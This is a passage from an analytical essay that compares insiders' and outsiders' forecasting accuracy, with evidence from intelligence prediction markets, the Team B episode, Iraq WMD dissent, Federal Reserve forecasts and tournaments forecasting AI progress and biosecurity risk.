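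The 34.7% figure comes from the winning method, "All Surveys Logit", which combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so it isn't a result for superforecasters alone either. The method took people's most recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise or more promising psychological test results, and then *extremized* the combined probability by pushing it closer to 0 or 1. Extremizing can help because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons might say 90%, but an average would still be 70%.

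Goldstein's team never scored a group made up only of superforecasters, but even the project's leaders have misreported its result. In 2017 Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the team had found superforecasters beating the analysts by roughly 30%. The consultancy Arb made the same mistake in its review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), and corrected it after a reader objected. ("technicalities" is a pseudonym.)

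The same study contains two other, rarely mentioned comparisons. The Arb review reports that a plain average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. The project also ran its own prediction market, and comparing the two markets is fairer because both sides use the same method. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a later article by two of the people behind the Arb review, reports that the project's market had a 10% advantage over the analysts' market, which wasn't statistically significant.

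| Outsiders' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted and extremized method | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | No comparison |

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect argument that superforecasters would have won by a similar amount. The following year, the project gave its superforecasters their own market, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit on the same questions. This makes the popular claim more plausible, but the argument links two comparisons from different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate.

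### What could explain the gap?

The method of combining forecasts probably explains much of the outsiders' lead. When both groups used markets, the gap was 10%, and most of the rest appeared only when the outsiders switched to a better method. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a member of the project who put the lead over the analysts at 25 or 30% and said superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin. So the project's market and the analysts' market performed about equally well, although only the analysts had access to secrets.

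But the improvement beyond the 10% can't all be credited to arithmetic, because All Surveys Logit also gave the best forecasters more influence. Goldstein's team chose the method after seeing the results, which makes it look slightly better than it is. In response to that concern, they said that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of its accuracy. No one has shown how the analysts would have done with the same method, which might have closed most of the gap.

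Another possibility is that the outsiders tried harder because they were paid. They received gift cards worth about $150 for a year's work, while the analysts earned only points. But the people in the project's own market presumably got the same reward and had only a small lead.

The objection about who took part is harder to dismiss. Analysts usually specialise, but in the market they could trade on any question. A co-author of *Keeping Score*, a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, asked in a comment on the Arb review whether an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a break from work. The market also excluded anyone without access to the classified network, and markets with few traders tend to correct bad prices slowly. The analysts' score may therefore be a poor measure of what the agencies'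 specialists knew.

The remaining explanation on Goldstein's list is secrecy. The analysts may have given too much weight to classified material, but the comparison can't separate this from the other causes. It's also possible that they used the material well but it had little bearing on the questions.

The evidence supports a claim that is weaker than Ignatius's but still surprising. On these 139 questions, access to classified information gave the analysts' market no visible advantage over a market of volunteers who read the news.

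### Intelligence reports against the internal market

Analysts normally write reports rather than trade shares, so testing those reports might be fairer to them, but it is also hard. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, complain that the US agencies don't systematically assess how accurate their estimates are. Most reports also express uncertainty in phrases such as "we cannot rule out" rather than as numerical probabilities, which are needed to calculate a Brier score.

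Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to get around this. They took 41 classified reports, each reflecting the consensus of several agencies' experts, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the internal market. Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and those the analysts inferred from the reports were off by 42.

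The market had more recent news, because the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but this doesn't seem to explain much of its lead. When Stastny and Lehner asked the readers to update their interpretations in light of current events, the average error fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also smaller where the delay was longer.

The more serious objection is that the readers may not have measured the reports' forecasts properly. For 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, went back to the data and looked at the readers' own forecasts, which they had given before opening each report:

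| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Internal market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, updated for current events | 0.238 |

Individual readers forecasting alone, without the report, were about as accurate as the market. Their interpretations of the report were less accurate than their own forecasts, and the better forecasters also interpreted it more accurately. Mandel concludes that the study in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it. He thinks the readers' own opinions influenced their interpretations and the difficulty of the task added noise.

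This is a strong objection to the original conclusion, but it doesn't vindicate the reports. If the reports contained clear and accurate forecasts, experienced readers should have been able to extract them. The experts may have known more than their reports conveyed, but that would still be a problem for anyone relying on the reports.

Mandel also calculates that the readers' own forecasts improved to an average score of 0.150 after they read the reports, slightly better than the market. Taken literally, this result is odd, because the standard deviation he gives, 0.355, is almost the largest possible for scores with that average and would require nearly every updated forecast to be close to 0% or 100%. When Stastny and Lehner counted cases, they found no significant improvement, with 113 forecasts becoming more accurate and 91 less accurate.

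The reports do seem to have helped in a smaller group of cases. On 37 occasions a reader moved away from the probability that the report implied, and 32 of those changes were improvements. Readers could apparently learn from an expert's account of what was driving events and still reject the expert's forecast. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it illustrates how inside information can be more useful than the insider's conclusion.

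Everyone in this study, including the market's traders, had access to classified reports, so the study tests specialist knowledge and forecasting methods more than access to secret information.

### A good record for insiders

The best evidence in the analysts' favor comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, so readers didn't have to guess what they meant. In 94% of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50%.

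Their average Brier score was 0.074, which is uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

Resolution was 76% of uncertainty, so the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. The figure is sometimes misquoted as the share of forecasts that were right. The best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research explained about 20% of the variance. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, unlike Slovic's handicappers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers made the analysts cautious.

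But the analysts were answering their own questions. One typical forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and a well-read outsider might have said much the same. No outsiders forecast the same events, so we can't tell from the low score how much inside information helped the analysts. For the same reason, the score shouldn't be compared with the American market's 0.188.

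The researchers also had to leave out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous. Including those with partial scores raised the average only to 0.090, so the result doesn't depend on the exclusions. Vague wording seems to be a persistent problem, because *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) also reports that a large proportion of forecasts couldn't be scored.

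In the Canadian data, senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909 on a standard measure of this skill, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Experience might account for the difference, or the agency might have kept and promoted its better forecasters.

### How much of the forecasters' edge was lower noise?

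The Good Judgment Project got more accurate forecasts by training people in probability, putting them in teams, and picking out the superforecasters. Any of these methods could work by reducing bias or noise, or by helping people extract more information from the news. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) built the BIN (bias, information and noise) model to separate these three effects.

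The model imagines that a hidden quantity Z* decides each event, which happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster looks at the available evidence and forms an impression of that quantity, Z. The three parts are then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

Information is the part of a forecaster's impression that varies with the factors that decide the event, and noise is the rest of the impression's variation. Nobody observes the impression (Z) or those factors (Z*), but researchers can estimate bias, information and noise from forecasts and outcomes over many questions.

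A small amount of noise can cancel a large advantage in information. Suppose events happen half the time, Z* has a variance of 1, and neither judge is biased. An insider has information of 0.5 and an outsider has 0.3. Without noise, the insider's expected Brier score is 0.167 and the outsider's is 0.202. If the insider has noise of 0.25 and mistakes it for information, the insider's expected score rises to 0.205, slightly worse than the outsider's.

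Satopää and colleagues found that lower noise accounted for roughly half of the improvement from training, teams and selection, and that less bias and more information accounted for the rest. On this account, superforecasters differ from other volunteers more in being consistent and reacting less to things that don't matter than in how much they know.

The comparison covers better and worse forecasters within the project, who all relied on public information, so it doesn't show how much of the 34.7% gap with the analysts came from noise. Weighting and averaging thousands of forecasts must have removed a lot of it, though. If noise was the main problem, the intelligence agencies could have fixed it without outsiders by training their own analysts and combining their forecasts better.

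IFP describes a project by the forecasting company Hypermind on 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and the best results came from experts who were also experienced forecasters.

### Where inside information clearly pays

For many years the staff of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, were much better at forecasting inflation than anyone outside. They prepare forecasts before each policy meeting, and the Fed keeps these secret for about five years, so private forecasters can't copy them. Christina and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, used data up to 1991 to estimate how much weight each forecast deserved:

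$$\text{inflation} = a + b_F \times \text{Fed forecast} + b_P \times \text{private forecast} + \text{error}$$

Romer and Romer found that the Fed's weight was close to 1 and the private forecasters' was close to 0. If each forecast had contained useful information that the other lacked, both weights would have been well above zero. Someone with both forecasts should therefore have more or less ignored the private one, just as someone with the insider's estimate in the lake example should ignore the outsider's.

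Romer and Romer thought the Fed's advantage most likely came from the very large amount of work it put into forecasting, rather than mainly from knowing its own plans for interest rates. If so, the Fed's staff were better because of effort and expertise, which a well-funded outsider could in principle match.

The Fed's advantage has since shrunk. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed beat outside forecasters only on inflation, and only over very short horizons. Gamber and Smith (2009) found that its lead on inflation had narrowed since the mid-1980s, especially after 1994, when the Fed began announcing its interest-rate target immediately. Greater openness may have helped outsiders catch up. But D'Agostino and Whelan also found that both the Fed and outsiders had become much worse relative to very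 simple forecasting rules, so the gap may have narrowed partly because there was less that any skilled forecaster could predict.

Company managers have a more obvious kind of inside information. They see orders, costs and inventories before anyone else, and they decide what the company will do next. Even so, Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) found in *Do Managers Always Know Better?* that managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share were more accurate than outside analysts' forecasts only about half the time.

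Whether managers or analysts were more accurate depended on what drove the company's earnings. Managers did better when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, for example when the company had unusually high inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. Analysts did better when the company's fortunes moved with wider economic conditions, including national output and energy costs. Analysts often specialise in one industry, but the researchers found no sign that this helped them understand it better than managers did.

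This pattern helps explain some of the mixed evidence from intelligence. Secrets should help most when an outcome depends on a decision that a few people have already made in private. Insiders were clearly ahead in IFP's example, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. US intelligence was warning of a notable risk by early December 2021, and later of a very high one, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February.

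They were much less successful at predicting what would happen next. News outlets reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Knowing Russia's plans helped greatly in predicting the attack, but the outcome of the war also depended on Ukrainian resistance and on how well the Russian army could carry out those plans.

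## What happens when outsiders bring different assumptions?

The volunteers who forecast against American intelligence analysts had different information, methods and incentives, so their results don't show the effect of different assumptions alone. A 1976 exercise came closer to isolating that effect. The CIA let Team B, a group of outsiders who distrusted the official view of the Soviet Union, write a rival assessment using the same classified data as the government's analysts.

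Sharing the data with the outsiders, Team B, removed most of their information disadvantage, though they had only about twelve weeks to study it. If Team B had also started from the same prior as the analysts, and the analysts had reasoned perfectly and honestly, Team B's answer would have added nothing to theirs. But Team B's main complaint was that the analysts' prior was wrong.

### Who asked for a second opinion?

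Every year the US intelligence agencies jointly assessed Soviet nuclear forces in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal report for senior officials. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates underrated Soviet progress. Its chairman gave President Ford a letter about this on 8 August 1975, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. The letter proposed a *competitive analysis*, which means giving the same question to a second team and comparing the answers.

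William Colby, then head of the CIA, persuaded the board to examine the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that one too and repeated its request in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. Bush approved the draft ground rules by writing "let her fly!! OK" on a note from his staff.

One of the three outside panels examined Soviet air defences, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategic objectives. People who talk about Team B nearly always mean the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

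### Choosing members for their views

Accounts differ on who picked Team B's members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the summary of an official inquiry, describes the advisory board as active in the selection. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insists that the CIA ran the search, that Bush appointed him, and that he chose the rest of the panel, subject to approval.

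Team B's members wrote in the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that they were "deliberately selected" from analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The National Institute for Public Policy, which still defends the exercise, cut this sentence when it reprinted the introduction. When Pipes asked officials whether his panel should act as judges or advocates, they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

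Choosing panelists for their pessimism makes their conclusion much less informative. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet threat is worse than the official estimate. A panel chosen only for expertise might say "worse" 70% of the time if the threat is worse and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hearing "worse" from that panel should raise the policymaker's probability to 60%. A panel chosen for its pessimism might say "worse" 95% of the time if the threat is worse and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the same answer should raise the probability only to 31%.

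The panel's arguments could still be useful, because a reader can check an argument whoever makes it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection of its members on roughly these grounds in a statement attached to the committee's report. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with them. This is a good reason to use Team B as a source of corrections, but not to replace the official estimate with Team B's or average the two.

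### How Team B's claims turned out

Team B argued that the analysts were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Most American strategists saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it. Team B believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, and it interpreted the evidence on particular weapons on that basis.

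Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, compared Team B's claims with what people learned later. He concludes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong.

| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
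| The mobile SS-16 missile programme would continue apace, and shorter-range SS-20s could be converted to reach the United States | No SS-16s were deployed and no SS-20s converted |
| The Soviet navy might already have new ways of detecting submarines, without using sound | No such threat appeared |
| The civilian economy put no real limit on strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not increase it for nine years |
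| Civil defence was on course to keep casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | The programme was large but ineffective |
| Within ten years, Soviet leaders might well expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

Some of these were warnings about what might happen, and Garthoff is a bit harsh in treating them as failed predictions. On submarines, for example, Team B ended up claiming only that the Soviets had some chance of success, whereas it thought the official estimate implied they had none. But all the warnings pointed the same way, and none came true. One wrong belief about what Soviet leaders wanted could produce most of these mistakes, so they weren't independent.

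The submarine case shows how analysts with a strong prior can explain away contrary evidence. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting submarines without sound, and that American intelligence hadn't found a working system. Failed research would have explained the absence, but Team B called it "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed some systems.

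Soviet intentions are harder to check than bomber numbers. Garthoff accepts that intelligence can't fully settle what the leaders believed, but he says there has been no evidence that they ever thought they could achieve war-winning superiority. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the same buildup, adds that a first strike's outcome would have been so uncertain that even a theoretical ability to launch one probably couldn't have brought political gains.

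### The official record was poor too

Team B was right that earlier estimates had gone badly wrong. Garthoff gives the agencies' forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy:

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

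The agencies first predicted far too many missiles and then, for several years, far too few. Garthoff partly blames the later error on the assumption that Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force than America's because that would be enough for deterrence. Team B was therefore right that the analysts had relied on a faulty assumption. But Garthoff thinks the analysts should have expected the Soviet Union to want what the United States already had, so a little more mirror-imaging would have helped on this point.

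The analysts had also begun to correct themselves. By 1973 they thought the Soviet Union had probably decided to seek at least equality and would take a margin of superiority if it could, and Team B conceded that the estimates of the previous two years were more realistic. Garthoff says the analysts generally overstated the threat from this period on. If he is right, the advisory board asked for a correction to a bias that had already reversed. If an insider's estimate is 1 too high and an outsider's is 3 too high, their average is 2 too high, which is worse than the insider's estimate alone.

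New evidence didn't necessarily bring the two sides together. In 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Team B took the higher figure as support for its view that the Soviets put the military first, but it could also mean that they were spending inefficiently. The State Department quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, telling Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength".

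### Did the technical panels do better?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between insiders and outsiders on the technical questions and said that the air-defence and accuracy panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. But the published summary doesn't identify which of their criticisms were right.

The accuracy panel believed that Soviet missiles were more accurate than officially estimated, which mattered because a missile has to land very close to an underground silo to destroy it. After 1976 the agencies generally assumed that the first Soviet missiles with multiple warheads had a typical error of about 400 metres, rather than 470. Garthoff sets the two technical panels aside, but his list of Team B's mistakes includes exaggerating the accuracy of two of those missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies may therefore have revised their estimate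 in the wrong direction after what the senators considered a productive exchange.

The objectives panel's meeting with the official team, Team A, on 5 November 1976 was much less productive. Team A's leader left the opening to his junior staff, and Pipes recalls that a single question from his side left their spokesman open-mouthed and unable to answer. The senators criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The meeting humiliated the CIA, but it was mostly a test of seniority and debating skill.

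People still disagree about how much Team B changed the estimate. Pipes says the CIA drastically revised its draft after the meeting. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, replied in a 1986 letter that concern had been growing for years because of new evidence. He said his team adopted some valid points from the three panels but not their overall views. The senators also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

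### The Senate's findings and Pipes's defence

The committee concluded that asking outside experts to review the estimates was legitimate and should continue. It accepted some of Team B's criticisms, especially on technical intelligence questions. But it found that the objectives panel reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and that its membership had therefore determined the outcome in advance. It recommended that future panels be broadly representative.

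The committee did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was right in principle, but in 1978 the senators had little way to check. Moynihan noted that Team B's view had gone from "heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" within a year, which is evidence that the view was persuasive, not that it was true.

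Pipes makes a similar complaint to Wallop's. Politicians and journalists argued about Team B's motives, he writes, and almost nobody asked whether the Soviet Union was in fact seeking superiority. He also had grounds to doubt the inquiry's neutrality, since a recently retired CIA employee drafted the committee's report. (The committee did revise the draft after Pipes and two colleagues objected to it.)

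His strongest argument is that a panel that only offered a different number would have achieved little, because the analysts would have carried on as before once it disbanded. Team B therefore criticised their methods too. Some insiders took this seriously. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal draft, considered whether Team B's report was "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". One official, in a comment the CIA has since released, agreed that Team B's report was a disturbing portrayal of the intelligence record. Stoertz thought estimates had improved by 1986, with more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and gave the three panels some of the credit.

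Stoertz also suggested that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's belief that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Pipes answered that the leaders had stopped boasting that they could win largely because publicity about Team B had shown them how much the boasts hurt their image. That could be true, but it means he counted both the boasts and their disappearance as consistent with his view.

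### Dissent over Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 estimate, most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

Two groups outside the CIA but inside the government disagreed. The Energy Department, which had centrifuge specialists in its laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for something else, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and went further, saying that the evidence didn't make a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear programme. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

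Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no sign of a serious effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The Energy Department's expertise had led it to the right conclusion about the tubes, but it misjudged the programme, apparently because it shared the general belief about what Saddam Hussein was doing. The State Department's bureau, which had no centrifuge laboratory, judged the programme better because it demanded more evidence before accepting that belief.

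Nobody had picked either group for its answer. Both were permanent parts of the system with a right to dissent, so their disagreement was informative in a way that Team B's wasn't. But neither challenged the majority's judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. Both had started with the same assumption as everyone else. A presidential commission later found that analysts had often explained missing evidence as a result of Iraqi deception, which closely resembles Team B's reasoning about submarines.

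### The red team on the bin Laden compound

By early 2011 CIA analysts had traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden was living there. Before President Obama decided on a raid, officials asked a *red team*, a group that challenges a plan or argument to find its faults, to review the case. Its members hadn't worked on the hunt.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the estimates Obama heard ranged from 30 or 40% up to 95%. Accounts differ in detail, but they generally put the red team's estimates at around 40 to 60% and those of the CIA officers closest to the case between 60 and 95%.

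The differing estimates of whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound are a clear example of different priors. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at about 60%. By his account, he told Obama that people disagreed even though they had the same information. The counterterrorism analysts had recently had a run of successes and trusted their judgment, while those who had been through the Iraq failure were more cautious. Morell even thought the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

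Bin Laden was in the compound, so the higher estimates scored better, but a single case is very weak evidence about who judged better. If one person gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 50%, and the event happens, that favors the first estimate by only 1.6 to 1. Obama reportedly found the spread of estimates confusing and treated the question as a coin flip. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single number, and that there is no reason for that number to be 50%.

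The red team's lower figures were useful second opinions if its members reported what they believed. But if they lowered their figures because their job was to attack the case, Obama should have given the figures less weight and concentrated on the objections.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have tested whether it helps to appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal regardless of what they believe. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups given a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than groups given only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for a related method in which critics build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Team B did some of both. Its criticisms of past estimates proved more accurate than its own account of Soviet aims, though one case can't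 confirm a pattern found in experiments.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigning someone to play devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. In a related experiment the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that hearing the criticism was a formality they had now completed.

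These experiments measured decisions and ideas in small groups, not the accuracy of forecasts about secretive governments. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pipes and his colleagues clearly meant what they wrote, and so did the State Department's analysts in 2002. Sincere dissenters may put more effort into their arguments and be taken more seriously, but those chosen for a known opinion will still report that opinion.

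### When is a different prior useful?

Different starting assumptions matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose an insider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival government wants war-winning superiority, and an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance. If they see evidence that is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they end up at 27% and 86%. If the evidence is instead 100 times as likely, they end up at 96% and 99.8%, so their starting points hardly matter.

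Satellite photographs of missile silos were strong enough evidence to end the argument about how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, even though priors had differed by hundreds. Evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted was much weaker, so an outsider with a better prior could have judged their intentions more accurately than the insiders did. The weak evidence also meant that an outsider with a worse prior could sound convincing for years.

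The source of an outsider's prior therefore matters. Long experience of similar cases is a reasonable source, and so is a general habit such as expecting little change, which many forecasters brought to questions about AI. Nobody chose these forecasters for the answer their habit would give on one question. But the advisory board asked for a panel that would look for a greater threat, and nobody commissioned one to look for a smaller threat. Garthoff thinks a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976.

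Wallop wanted several competing teams, each making the best case it could. This would address the problem if the teams started from different assumptions. The committee's broadly representative panel would also address it, but might produce a bland compromise. Either approach would work better if each team had to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. Team B, for example, would have had to say how many more years without a working submarine detector would count against its view.

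## Who judged AI progress better, generalist forecasters or specialists?

Generalist forecasters expected little change in AI just as progress was speeding up, though that expectation is sensible in most fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, recorded their views in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The organisers classified experts by their publications and work history, so the tournament mostly shows the value of knowing a field, rather than of seeing a company's private files.

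Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good reasons. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what others will say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the participants who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

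The two groups' median estimates for AI were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

### Why did months of argument change so little?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed because they wouldn't soon face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. This would fit their finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

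Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). One wanted calls instead of comment threads. Another said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore only weak evidence that argument can't settle the question, though it shows that paying people to persuade each other isn't enough.

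Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

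A small pilot study gave a similar result. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the institute asked eight people with AI expertise and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. But the groups remained far apart on extreme social consequences, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Tests of what AI can do might therefore settle much of the disagreement about speed, but not the disagreement about how fast progress would affect society.

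### What had happened by 2025?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had badly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more:

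| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

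If these were four yes-or-no questions, the specialists' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The olympiad result alone favors the specialists by about 3.7 to 1. But the four results shouldn't count as separate wins, because one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all the errors.

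Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology rather than greater knowledge of AI.

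### Two forecasts about AI and biology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't be able to do this until after 2030.

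OpenAI's o3 model had outscored expert virologists on the test by April 2025, before the study came out. It scored 43.8%, while the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The study's experts had said that this capability would make an epidemic five times as likely, so by their own reasoning, their error about its timing also made their baseline estimate of the risk too low. Averaging their forecasts with the generalists' wouldn't have helped much, because both groups made the same mistake.

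A laboratory trial produced a surprise in the other direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the results with forecasts made beforehand:

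| Novices completing all three core tasks | Superforecasters' median | Virologists' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

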